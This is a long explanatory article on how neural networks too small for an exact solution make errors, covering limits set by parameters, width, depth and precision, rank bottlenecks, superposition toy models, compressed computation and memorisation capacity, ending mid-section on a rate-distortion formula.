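# How neural networks err when they are too small for an exact solution

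## What it means for a network to be too small, and for errors to have a pattern

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic on a large store of adjustable numbers. Engineers supply examples rather than writing the rule themselves, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers until the outputs are close to the right ones. Close is good enough for many tasks, but less often for a structured task, one whose right answers follow from a rule, such as adding two numbers or deciding whether any road joins two towns on a map. An exact solution to such a task is a computation that gives the right answer on every allowed input. Some networks are too small for any exact solution, so they get some inputs wrong, though they still produce an answer every time. Their errors may follow a simpler rule, in which case an observer who knew that rule could predict which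 inputs will fail, or they may have no pattern that anyone can state.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard description of a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds numbers called biases and, except in the last layer, passes the result through a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the size of the largest layer between input and output. The weights and biases together are the parameters. A network with depth L, width W throughout, d inputs and one output has (L − 2)W² + LW + Wd + 1 parameters. For example, a network with three layers, width ten, two inputs and one output has 151.

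A loss function measures how far an output is from the right answer. Training changes the network's parameters step by step to lower the average loss on a sample of examples. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights, so the same training procedure gives a different network when the seed changes.

### Four ways to run short

Capacity is the limit on what a network can compute or store, and four different quantities set it.

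A network can have too few parameters for an exact solution. Suppose that one design must be able to put 1,000 yes-or-no inputs into any order, with the parameters alone deciding which order. There are 1,000! orders and each needs its own setting of the parameters, so the parameters of any such design must hold at least log₂(1,000!) bits, or about 8,500. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a bound of the same form holds even if the network is allowed to err on some inputs.

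Width sets a different limit, on rank, which is the number of independent directions in a table of weights. If a last hidden layer of two units feeds a thousand output scores, any two of those scores will generally determine the other 998. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (2025) calls this a "rank bottleneck". The harm depends on what the scores are used for. In a language model, the bottleneck restricts the probabilities the model can assign to the next word, but *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that in theory it does not restrict which word can be the most probable.

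Depth matters for tasks that need steps in sequence. The usual test is deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph (a set of points with links between them). Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Each layer can triple the distance over which information travels, so a network with L layers can handle every graph whose nodes lie at most 3^L steps apart (nine steps for two layers, 27 for three). At least when its weights are non-negative, such a network always fails on some graph with two nodes 3^L + 1 steps apart.

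Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers suffice for graphs of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers for up to 2.1 billion. Whether width can replace depth is less settled. In their analysis, width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length, while *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) finds that width proportional to the number of nodes is enough for connectivity at fixed depth. The two results use different formal models of a transformer, and applying either to a real network would be unwise without checking which model fits.

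The fourth quantity is precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, studied the task of checking whether two strings of bits are identical. For every p, they found a version of the task that a one-layer transformer can do with p bits of precision but not with p − 1, however it is trained. Results surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) imply that a transformer with fixed depth and fixed precision cannot decide, for strings of every length, whether ones outnumber zeros.

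### Making a trained network smaller

Engineers also shrink networks after training, to save memory and computing time. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) describes three of the main methods. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Quantisation stores the numbers with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to four cuts memory eightfold and leaves only 16 possible values for each stored number. Low-rank approximation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. At rank 50, a 1,000 by 1,000 table shrinks from a million numbers to 100,000. The fourth main method, distillation, trains a small "student" network to imitate the outputs or inner workings of a large "teacher".

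How a smaller network errs depends a good deal on which capacity was cut. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared two half-size versions of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. One had fewer layers and the other had narrower layers, and both then went through the same distillation. They scored similarly on multiple-choice tests of knowledge, keeping 92% and 95% of the original's score. On school mathematics problems, the original got 77% right, the narrower version 52% and the shallower version 30%.

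### Three adding machines

Suppose two adding machines each get 900 of the same 1,000 sums right. The first, the carry machine, fails on every sum that needs two carries and on no others. Given 457 + 268, it drops the second carry and prints 625 instead of 725. The second, the dice machine, has a one in ten chance of printing a random wrong number each time it adds, whatever the sum.

Accuracy does not tell them apart, but repetition does. Run every sum five times and take the majority answer. The dice machine now fails only if at least three tries out of five go wrong, and the chance of that is

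10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

Its error rate drops from 10% to about 0.9%. The carry machine prints the same wrong answer all five times, so its error rate stays at 10%. But anyone who knows its fault can do the two-carry sums by hand and trust the machine with the rest.

An error that keeps recurring does not necessarily have a pattern. Suppose a factory builds a "list machine" by picking 100 sums at random and wiring in a wrong answer to each. The machine repeats the same errors every time, so voting over repeated runs can't correct them, yet no description shorter than the list itself specifies where it will fail. A trained network can also repeat errors that have no pattern. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, the computation inside a transformer involves no chance. Chance enters afterwards, when a program draws the next word at random from the model's probabilities.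 Without that random draw, every error recurs, whether or not it is part of a pattern.

"Systematic or scattered?" is therefore three questions, and the machines answer them differently.

| | Do the errors cluster on a describable class of inputs? | Do they recur in a new copy, built with another seed? | Do they recur when the same copy runs again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry machine | Yes | Yes, if the fault is in the design | Yes |
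| Dice machine | No | No | No |
| List machine | No | No, the factory draws a new list | Yes |

The first column defines the terms. An error is systematic if a rule simpler than a list of the errors predicts it from the input. Often that rule is a heuristic that gives the right answer on many inputs and fails on an identifiable class of others, as in small transformers that learn to find greatest common divisors. An error is scattered if no known simple rule predicts which input goes wrong or what the wrong answer will be. A scattered error may still follow a rule that no one has found. Retraining the network gives separate evidence about how much of the error comes from the training recipe and how much from the luck of one run (roughly what statisticians call bias and variance).

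Most evidence from language models bears on the last column only. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 answers from each of two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A majority vote did worse than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, although average accuracy rose slightly because a few questions gained a lot. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. The carry machine and the list machine would both behave this way under voting. Voting backfired most often in chemistry, but the data were too thin to explain why, so nobody can yet say whether the affected questions share a describable feature.

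How often a model repeats the same error depends on more than its weights. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the models' weights. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons.

The evidence on whether different models make the same errors is harder to interpret. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all agreed in meaning with the wrong answer the model gave with sampling off. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, which resembles the list machine. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed the same multiple-choice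 question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The two figures conflict less than they seem to. The 87% covers only questions that the models had already missed, each with a short list of options, whereas a question counts toward the 9.6% only if the second model also missed it in every sample. Neither figure measures the effect of retraining, since models from different makers differ in much more than their random seed.

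### Three causes that look alike

When a small network fails, size is the obvious suspect. But the network may be able to represent the solution and training may not have found it. Or the training data may fit several rules equally well and leave the right one undetermined. Jiao and colleagues give the formal versions. Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best that networks of the given kind can do. Statistical error comes from judging networks on a finite sample, and optimisation error is the distance by which training misses the best fit to that sample. On average, a trained network's excess loss is at most

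approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error.

This is an upper bound and not a breakdown, so nobody can read the share of each cause off a network's total error.

The causes of error can be seen separately in a toy case. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with one hidden layer to reproduce the curve y = x². These networks can only draw chains of straight segments, with at most one bend per hidden unit, so their width sets a minimum error. Halving the length of the segments cuts this minimum to a quarter, but never to zero. Across eight widths, with three seeds at each, every trained network's error was between 1.3 and 14.9 times its minimum. Width does not explain that excess. In a second experiment, the width stayed at twelve units while the number of training points rose from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052,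 though the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data had mostly improved the placement of the bends.

A network that makes errors is not necessarily too small, as the graph experiments of Ye and colleagues show. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The networks were almost perfect on new, similar graphs, but almost always made at least one error on a graph made of two separate ten-node chains. The ends of each chain are nine steps apart, which is within reach of two layers by the 3^L rule. The mathematical analysis suggests that the networks used a heuristic, treating two nodes as connected if both had many links. When the researchers changed only the training data, leaving out graphs with distances beyond the network's reach, the same kind of network learned the exact method.

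Depth still mattered here. According to the analysis, training on graphs that were too long for the network rewarded the heuristic, which then caused errors on graphs that were short enough. A shortage of capacity can thus cause errors even on inputs that the network is large enough to handle.

A claim that lack of capacity causes some error needs a controlled comparison in which only the network's size changes. The comparison must define size, hold the data and training procedure fixed, and use several seeds at each size. Rocha and colleagues' comparison of eight widths is a small example. Comparing two language models from the same developer usually doesn't qualify, because their data may differ too. Comparing a trained network with a compressed copy of itself comes closer, provided the copy isn't trained further.

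Even an experiment that changes only a network's size can mislead slightly, because size affects two sources of error. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that enlarging a network lowers the bound on approximation error but raises the bound on error from finite data. A proof that covers every possible setting of the weights avoids this problem, but the one by Chakrabarti and colleagues applies only to single-layer transformers.

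## Mathematical results and toy networks with too narrow a layer

For linear networks, the simplest kind, mathematicians can calculate exactly which errors a narrow layer causes. These networks don't apply a function between layers, such as ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, so two tables in a row can be combined into one that gives the same output.

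If a linear network has a hidden layer of r units, the product of its weight matrices has rank r or less, however wide the other layers are. When the correct answers form a matrix of higher rank, the network has no exact solution. Training still ends at some matrix, and the errors are the differences between that matrix and the correct one.

### The best table of a given rank

Any table of numbers is a sum of modes. Each mode links one pattern over the inputs with one pattern over the outputs and has a strength, called its singular value. The rank of the table is the number of modes with a singular value above zero.

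Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that the closest table of rank r to a given table keeps its r strongest modes unchanged and drops the rest. The closest table is the one with the smallest sum of squared differences between entries, and that sum equals the sum of the squared strengths of the dropped modes. The closest table is unique if the weakest mode kept is stronger than the strongest mode dropped. Leon Mirsky extended the theorem in 1960 to every error measure that depends only on the singular values (Duan and Montúfar, 2025, *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*). For error measures in general, finding the closest table is hard.

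Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, connected the Eckart–Young theorem, which concerns tables, to training. They analysed gradient descent, the standard method of step-by-step training, assuming squared-error loss and uncorrelated inputs. Under these assumptions, training can stall at any selection of r modes. With four modes and two hidden units, for example, it can stall at any of six pairs. Only the pair of strongest modes is stable; at the other five, a small disturbance sets training moving again. The network therefore ends at the Eckart–Young table from almost any starting point.

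Engineers apply the same theorem when they lower the rank of a trained language model's weight matrices. This minimises the error in the weights, but not necessarily the number of wrong answers.

### Four animals and seven properties

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The errors are easier to see in a variant with four animals. Suppose a linear network must give the properties of a canary, a robin, a salmon and a trout. All four move, the two birds fly and the two fish swim. Each animal also has one property of its own: the canary is yellow, the robin has a red breast, the salmon has pink flesh and the trout has spots. The right answers form a table of 28 entries, with 12 ones and 16 zeros.

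The modes follow from counting shared properties. Each animal has three properties. It shares two of them with the other animal of its kind and one with each animal of the other kind. This gives four modes:

- all four animals together: 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the strength is √7, or about 2.65
- birds against fish: 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the strength is √3, or about 1.73
- canary against robin: 3 − 2 = 1, so the strength is 1
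- salmon against trout: 3 − 2 = 1, so the strength is 1

With two hidden units, the network keeps only the top two modes, which don't distinguish the canary from the robin or the salmon from the trout. It therefore gives each bird the average of the two birds, and each fish the average of the two fish. With one hidden unit, it gives every animal the average of all four. The network's scores for the canary would be as follows, with the squared error for all 28 entries in the last column.

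| Hidden units | Moves | Flies | Swims | Yellow | Red breast | Pink flesh | Spots | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5 |

At width two, the network reproduces the shared properties exactly. Eight other entries are wrong by 0.5 each, so the squared error is 8 × 0.25 = 2, which matches the two dropped modes (1 + 1). At width one, only "moves" is still exact. The network outputs 0.5 for "flies" and "swims" for every animal, which adds 2 to the squared error. The four private properties add 0.75 each, which brings the total to 5, matching the theorem's 3 + 1 + 1.

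All of these errors are systematic. At width two, the rule "treat each animal as the average of its kind" predicts every wrong entry in every retrained copy.

At width three, however, the third unit has room for one more mode, and two modes would reduce the error equally. The network can keep either mode or any blend of the two, and the total squared error is 1 in every case. An angle θ describes the blend, with only the canary–robin mode kept at 0° and only the salmon–trout mode at 90°. The canary's score for "yellow" exceeds the robin's by cos² θ, and the salmon's score for "pink flesh" exceeds the trout's by sin² θ. These two gaps always add up to 1, whereas an exact solution would make each of them 1.

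The random starting weights set the angle. One seed might give the birds a gap of 0.9 and the fish a gap of 0.1, and another seed the reverse. A blend also adds small errors between the kinds. For example, at 45°, one fish scores 0.25 for "yellow" and the other scores −0.25.

A slight imbalance in the training data breaks the tie. Duan and Montúfar derive the general case, in which a mode's strength also depends on how often its inputs occur. If the birds appear twice as often as the fish, the canary–robin mode becomes √2 times as strong as the salmon–trout mode. Every seed then produces a network that gets the birds exactly right and blurs the two fish.

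If there is a clear gap between the last mode kept and the first one dropped, the task and the data are enough to predict the errors. If the two modes tie, we can still predict the total error and that only private properties will be wrong, but the random seed determines which animals have the largest errors.

A network that is wide enough can make the same errors if training stops too early. In the 2013 analysis by Saxe and colleagues, stronger modes grow sooner. If all the modes start at a strength of 0.001, their formula gives about 1.5 units of time for the √7 mode to reach half its final strength, 2.2 for the √3 mode and 3.5 for the last two. After 2.6 units, the birds–fish mode in a network with four hidden units is at 82% of its final strength, but the last two modes are at only 15%. An observer who saw only the network's answers might well mistake it for one with two hidden units.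 Longer training would distinguish the two, since only the wider network would learn the private properties. A simulated nonlinear network behaved much like the linear ones, though Saxe and colleagues thought this probably depends on the problem.

The guarantee that training finds the best table also depends on the loss. Duan and Montúfar cite work from 2020 showing that, for linear networks with a narrow layer, this guarantee is highly specific to squared error. With another loss, training can get stuck at a worse table, so the random seed may matter even when no modes tie.

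### Storing more features than dimensions

A network with ReLU can sometimes gain by storing more independent numbers than its narrow layer has units, but a linear network never does. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of numbers, which they called features, into a narrower layer and then recover the list. The features differed in importance, meaning their weight in the loss, and they varied the features' sparsity, meaning the share of the time that a feature is zero.

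The linear version always kept the most important features, one per dimension, and dropped the others. A version with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were always active. But when the features were mostly zero, it stored more of them than the layer had dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Features stored this way interfere with each other, because their directions overlap and reading one also picks up a little of the others.

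For example, a network can store two features in one dimension as the single number x₁ − x₂. The ReLU of that number estimates x₁, and the ReLU of its negative estimates x₂. If either feature is zero, both estimates are exact. If the features are 0.7 and 0.5, the stored number is 0.2 and the estimates are 0.2 and 0. These errors are perfectly predictable. When both features are active, the network outputs 0 for the smaller one and reduces the larger one by the smaller one's value.

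Whether sharing the dimension reduces the error depends on how often both features are active at once. Suppose that each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and, when active, takes a random value between 0 and 1. Sharing gives an expected squared error of p²/3, while storing only one feature and outputting zero for the other gives p/3. At p = 0.1, the error from sharing is a tenth as large. If both features are always active, sharing gives an error of 1/3, while dropping one gives only 1/12 because the network can output that feature's average value of 0.5.

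Larger toy networks showed the same pattern. With five features and two dimensions, the network of Elhage and colleagues kept two features when all five were always active. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in opposite pairs like x₁ and x₂ above, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network switched sharply between dropping a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own, so a small change in how common a feature is could turn an error that occurs whenever the feature is active into one that occurs only in a collision.

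Without a ReLU to filter the output, interference has a floor. If a layer of width d holds F features and a weighted sum reads out each one, the average squared interference between two features is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

For 100 features in 50 dimensions, the minimum mean squared overlap between feature directions is about 0.0101, so each active feature typically leaks about 10% of its value into every other feature's reading. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* that random arrangements of directions come within 0.05% of this minimum. Training therefore can't reduce the average much, but it can change how evenly the interference is spread across features.

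*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear readout of two sparse features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU readout, the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer. But the paper distinguishes storing features from computing new ones, and the latter generally needs a wider layer.

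### One hundred functions on 50 neurons

The compressed-computation model, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a small test of computing with too few neurons. The network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the others random values between −1 and 1, and has to return the ReLU of each. One neuron can compute one ReLU, but the network has only 50 neurons.

An obvious fallback is to give 50 functions a neuron each and always output zero for the other 50. For a function without a neuron, the loss is zero when its input x is negative and x² when x is positive, which averages 1/6 for an active input. The functions with neurons are exact, so the average loss over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.0833.

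The original network, trained with squared loss on sparse inputs, reached a loss below 0.0833 and seemed to be computing more than 50 functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the labels, the target outputs used in training. The original design mapped the inputs into 1,000 dimensions with a fixed random matrix and later read them back out, but the two steps did not cancel exactly. As a result, the label for each function contained small, unintended multiples of the other inputs.

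Bhagat and colleagues rebuilt the model as a plain network where they could control this noise. Without noise, the network did not beat the fallback on sparse inputs. Adding noise lowered the loss, up to a point. When they took a network trained with noise and trained it further on clean labels, its loss returned to the fallback's level. The neurons had mostly lined up with the 50 strongest directions in the table of noise, much as a narrow linear network keeps the strongest modes. This explanation isn't quite complete, because a network they built by hand from the noise table beat the fallback but not the trained network.

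The Eckart–Young theorem explains why clean labels leave so little room for improvement. Setting one input at a time to 1 and recording the 100 outputs gives a table of 100 rows and 100 columns. Every output is a weighted sum of the same 50 neurons, with no ReLU afterwards, so the table has rank 50 at most. The correct table has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all 100 of its modes have strength 1. The closest table of rank 50 drops 50 of these modes, which gives a squared error of 50, the same as the fallback. Because the network has no biases, its outputs grow in proportion to a single positive input, so the same argument holds for every positive value. No network of this design can therefore reach a loss below 0.0833 when only one input is active at a time.

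The theorem does not require the network to ignore half of the functions, because the modes all tie. If one neuron serves two functions, it can output 0.5 for both whichever input is active, as in the canary and robin example. The network then makes four errors of 0.5 over the two inputs, for a total squared error of 4 × 0.25 = 1. Ignoring one function instead causes a single error of 1, which gives the same total.

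### A few functions very wrong, or all of them slightly wrong

The tie disappears if the loss raises errors to a power other than 2. With exponent q, four errors of 0.5 give a total loss of 4 × 0.5^q = 2^(2 − q), while a single error of 1 gives a loss of 1. Sharing the error therefore gives a lower loss whenever q is greater than 2. At q = 4, the loss from sharing is a quarter of the loss from the single error.

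Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, ran this comparison with clean labels. On average, two of the 100 inputs were active at a time. With squared loss, the trained network computed half of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. With fourth-power loss, it computed all 100 about equally well. The fallback's fourth-power loss was about 28 times as high as this network's.

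They then varied the loss exponent and measured how unevenly the error was spread across functions by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 if the network computes half of the functions perfectly and is equally wrong on the others. It was 0.999 for squared loss and between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across ten seeds. A larger network, with 500 neurons for 1,000 functions, also spread its error evenly under fourth-power loss (a ratio of 0.06), though they did not check whether it used the same internal mechanism.

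With fourth-power loss, each function used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. Two kinds of error resulted:

- Every active output was too low by nearly the same proportion. With one input switched on at value x, the network returned about 0.81x. This is a systematic error, and an observer could correct it by dividing by 0.81.
- Active inputs also leaked into the outputs of other functions that used the same neurons. The undershoot was a response to these leaks, since shrinking every output shrinks the leaks too. Dividing by 0.81 would make them 23% larger.

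The leaks are harder to predict from outside. All 100 functions are alike, so only the seed can determine which of them share neurons. The exact assignment of functions to neurons hardly affects performance. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced it with a regular one they had designed, the loss was only 12% higher than the trained network's. The leaks in one network recur every time it runs, like the errors of the list machine, but a retrained network would have different ones.

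Squared loss gives a similar result. Within one network, a list of the 50 ignored functions predicts nearly every failure, on any combination of inputs. A new seed should produce a different list, so the task and the loss predict the form of the error but not which functions it affects.

A second experiment supports the idea that the loss function determines whether a shortage of neurons affects a few functions or all of them. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks at four widths up to 400, with two ratios of features to width and two levels of sparsity. Under fourth-power loss, interference was within 0.02% of the minimum. Under squared loss, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, and at least one feature could not be recovered by any linear readout, even when only one feature was active. At the largest width, the networks trained with fourth-power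 loss did not fail in this way until about ten features were active. These thresholds apply to worst-case inputs rather than typical ones.

But squared loss does not always make a network drop functions. Elhage and colleagues used a weighted squared loss, and their networks shared dimensions whenever the features were sparse enough. The rank argument did not apply because their ReLU came after the narrow layer and could remove small amounts of interference. The outcome also depends on the labels. With the noisy labels that Bhagat and colleagues studied, squared loss produced a network that computed every function to about 70%.

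A third exception comes from a different task. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on 100 yes-or-no inputs, three of which were active at a time. The network had to compute, for every pair of inputs, whether both were active. There are 4,950 pairs, and the standard network had 1,000 neurons. The squared loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which one or both inputs of a pair were active. Every neuron ended up contributing to every output, even when Newgas provided 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair.

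In these networks, each neuron gives each input either a small positive weight or a larger negative one, with no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, some neurons give both the same weight and others give them different weights. Subtracting the second group's total activity from the first's and scaling the result gives 1 if both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Other active inputs introduce errors, which averaging over many neurons reduces. Newgas estimates that the variance of the error grows with the square of the number of active inputs and is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. The errors look scattered because they depend on how the weights of unrelated inputs happen to combine.

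With ten or more active inputs, the pattern could change completely, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks counted the active inputs in each pair instead of checking whether both were active. Each active input added roughly 0.4 to the pair's score, so pairs with two active inputs scored 0.8, those with one scored 0.4 and those with none scored 0. This heuristic makes predictable errors, since pairs with exactly one active input always score too high. The loss was the same as before, and only the density of the inputs had changed.

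The exponent of the loss therefore determines whether the network drops some functions or has them share neurons in one kind of toy model, where the functions are interchangeable and the output is a plain weighted sum of too few neurons. Dropping and sharing give equal or nearly equal squared loss there, so which one gives the lower loss depends on the exponent. In the other toy models, the outcome was determined by sparsity, importance, the labels or the position of the ReLU. It's also unclear why training under squared loss drops functions at all, since the theorem permits both outcomes and sharing can give an equally low loss.

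### How many functions fit, and how many errors help

Toy experiments show what training found at particular sizes, while Adler and Shavit proved limits that hold for every network of a given size, however its weights were set. One of their test tasks is like Newgas's, but the network has to compute only a chosen set of m pairs, in a chosen order. For almost every choice, the parameters need at least on the order of m log m bits in total. If each parameter has a fixed number of bits, this requires on the order of √(m log m) neurons.

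The bound implies that a layer of n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such functions. Doubling the neurons raises this limit by a little less than a factor of four. The number of features that n neurons can represent without computing them is far larger, and may grow exponentially with n. The bound also limits how far pruning, quantisation or distillation can shrink a network without causing errors.

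Adler and Shavit also built networks by hand that come close to the limit and make no errors, as long as only a few inputs are active at once. In the simplest case, each pair of inputs feeds into its own random set of neurons. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the sum, so it is active only if both inputs are on. The sets overlap and cause interference, but later steps round values near 0 to exactly 0 and values near 1 to exactly 1. A network with yes-or-no outputs can therefore tolerate a good deal of interference without error, and begins to fail only when some of it crosses the rounding threshold. Rounding doesn't help in the model with 100 ReLU functions, where any small interference changes the answer.

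For networks that make errors, the bound depends on the kind of error. If the errors are random, repeated runs remove them and the original bound still holds. If the network may instead be permanently wrong on a share ε of the inputs, two tasks whose right answers differ on more than 2ε of the inputs need different parameter settings, because no single set of answers is within ε of both. There must therefore be at least as many settings as there are tasks in any set where every two tasks differ by that much. (Adler and Shavit call all permanent errors "systematic", which would include those of the list machine.)

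For the reordering task, this gives a lower bound of log₂ of ((1 − 2ε)N)! bits, where N is the number of possible inputs. With 1,000 inputs, the minimum is 8,500 bits if the network may make no errors, about 6,600 if it may fail on 10% of the inputs, and about 3,800 if it may fail on 25%.

A bound of this type limits the number of errors but not where they occur. The exception is when the tasks in a family differ on only one input. A network with no adjustable parameters can then be right on every other input, and an observer who knows the family knows where the errors will be. In most families the tasks differ on many inputs, and the bound does not determine which ones fail. Mathematicians use similar counting arguments to bound how many unrelated facts a memory can hold.

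The proofs concern yes-or-no functions with few active inputs. In the hand-built networks, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of active inputs. The sharpest bounds also assume that the outputs must come in a fixed order.

Toy models also have features that are independent, known in advance and often interchangeable, whereas in a trained language model some features are far more common or more useful than others. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of feature directions from trained models, most of them estimated by a method called a sparse autoencoder. All 40 spread interference less evenly than random directions would. When the researchers applied the same method to models with random weights, the unevenness almost disappeared, so it seems to come from what the models had learned. If that is right, too narrow a layer in a real model affects some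 features more than others, and the fourth-power networks, whose error is even, are a poor guide to that effect.

Sparsity may matter even more for structured tasks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer effectively uses per neuron. For compressed networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the ratio stayed at or below one, so the networks showed no superposition. They suggest the inputs were not sparse enough. In an addition problem, for example, every digit matters every time, so two digits can't share a neuron on the assumption that one is usually zero. If the toy results carry over, a network too narrow for such a task should omit whole features, as the linear network does with its weakest modes.

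## Mathematical results on storing more facts than memory allows

A network that has to recognise ten thousand serial numbers must store each one separately, because the numbers follow no rule and learning some of them doesn't help predict the others. Some of the narrow networks described earlier could fall back on something simpler, such as the average of two birds. Arbitrary facts have no useful average, so studying them shows how networks err when there is no structure to exploit.

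### How many bits a parameter holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random, which amounts to 47.6 bits per person. With a million people, each name adds about 7.3 bits, so the biographies hold about 55 million bits in total. They used each model's loss on the names and attributes to calculate the minimum number of bits that its weights must hold.

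When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over two bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. For models with one million to 500 million parameters, depth and width made little difference. Models learned nearly everything if the facts came to no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, so a million biographies need about 30 million parameters. With only 100 appearances per fact, the best models stored about one bit per parameter. When irrelevant text made up seven-eighths of the training data, models stored a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times as they did without it.

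In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead of biographies. Each string had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, or 704 bits. They measured memory as the number of bits the model's predictions saved in the shortest code for the strings. As they added strings, total memory rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete strings. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

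The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted everything a model had stored about its training data, and their models had nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, in models that also had to learn English sentences, and they checked that the models could use the facts to answer questions. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from each difference. Both figures describe what training achieved, so neither is a proven limit.

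### Recognising true claims with too little memory

We can use bits per parameter to estimate roughly how many facts fit, but not what happens when there are too many. Rate-distortion theory, which Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) survey in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, covers that problem. It gives the fewest bits a memory must keep for the average error to stay below a chosen level. For example, storing 1,000 coin tosses exactly takes 1,000 bits, but about 531 are enough if one toss in ten may be wrong.

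Guo and Li (2026) applied this theory to facts in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They considered a vast set of plausible claims, of which a few are true. Suppose the claims are "this 13-digit number is a valid ID" for each of the ten trillion possible numbers, and a random 10,000 of them are true. The network sees every true claim in training, and all other claims count as false. For any claim, it outputs a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. An exact solution needs about 31 bits per fact to specify which 10,000 of the ten trillion numbers are valid.

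Suppose that a memory has room for only two bits per fact but can consult an endless numbered series of random tables. Each table marks every claim "yes" with probability 1/4 and "no" otherwise. The chance that a given table marks all 10,000 true claims "yes" is (1/4)^10,000, so the first such table should appear after roughly 4^10,000 tries. Writing down its number takes about 20,000 bits, or two per fact. A memory that stores this number can look up the table and recognise every true claim. But the table's marks for false claims are still random, so about a quarter of those are marked "yes" too.

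If the tables mark claims "yes" with probability q instead, storing each fact takes log₂(1/q) bits. With m bits per fact, the tables therefore accept a fraction 2^(−m) of false claims, and each extra bit halves that fraction. Computer scientists have known this trade-off since 1978 from work on filters, which are compact data structures that recognise stored items but sometimes accept others.

Guo and Li extended the result from yes-or-no answers to scores. Let μ_K be the distribution of scores over true claims and μ_N the distribution over false ones. The minimum memory per fact, in bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

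KL(μ_K ‖ μ_N) = Σ μ_K(x) log₂(μ_K(x) / μ_N(x)), summed over all scores x.

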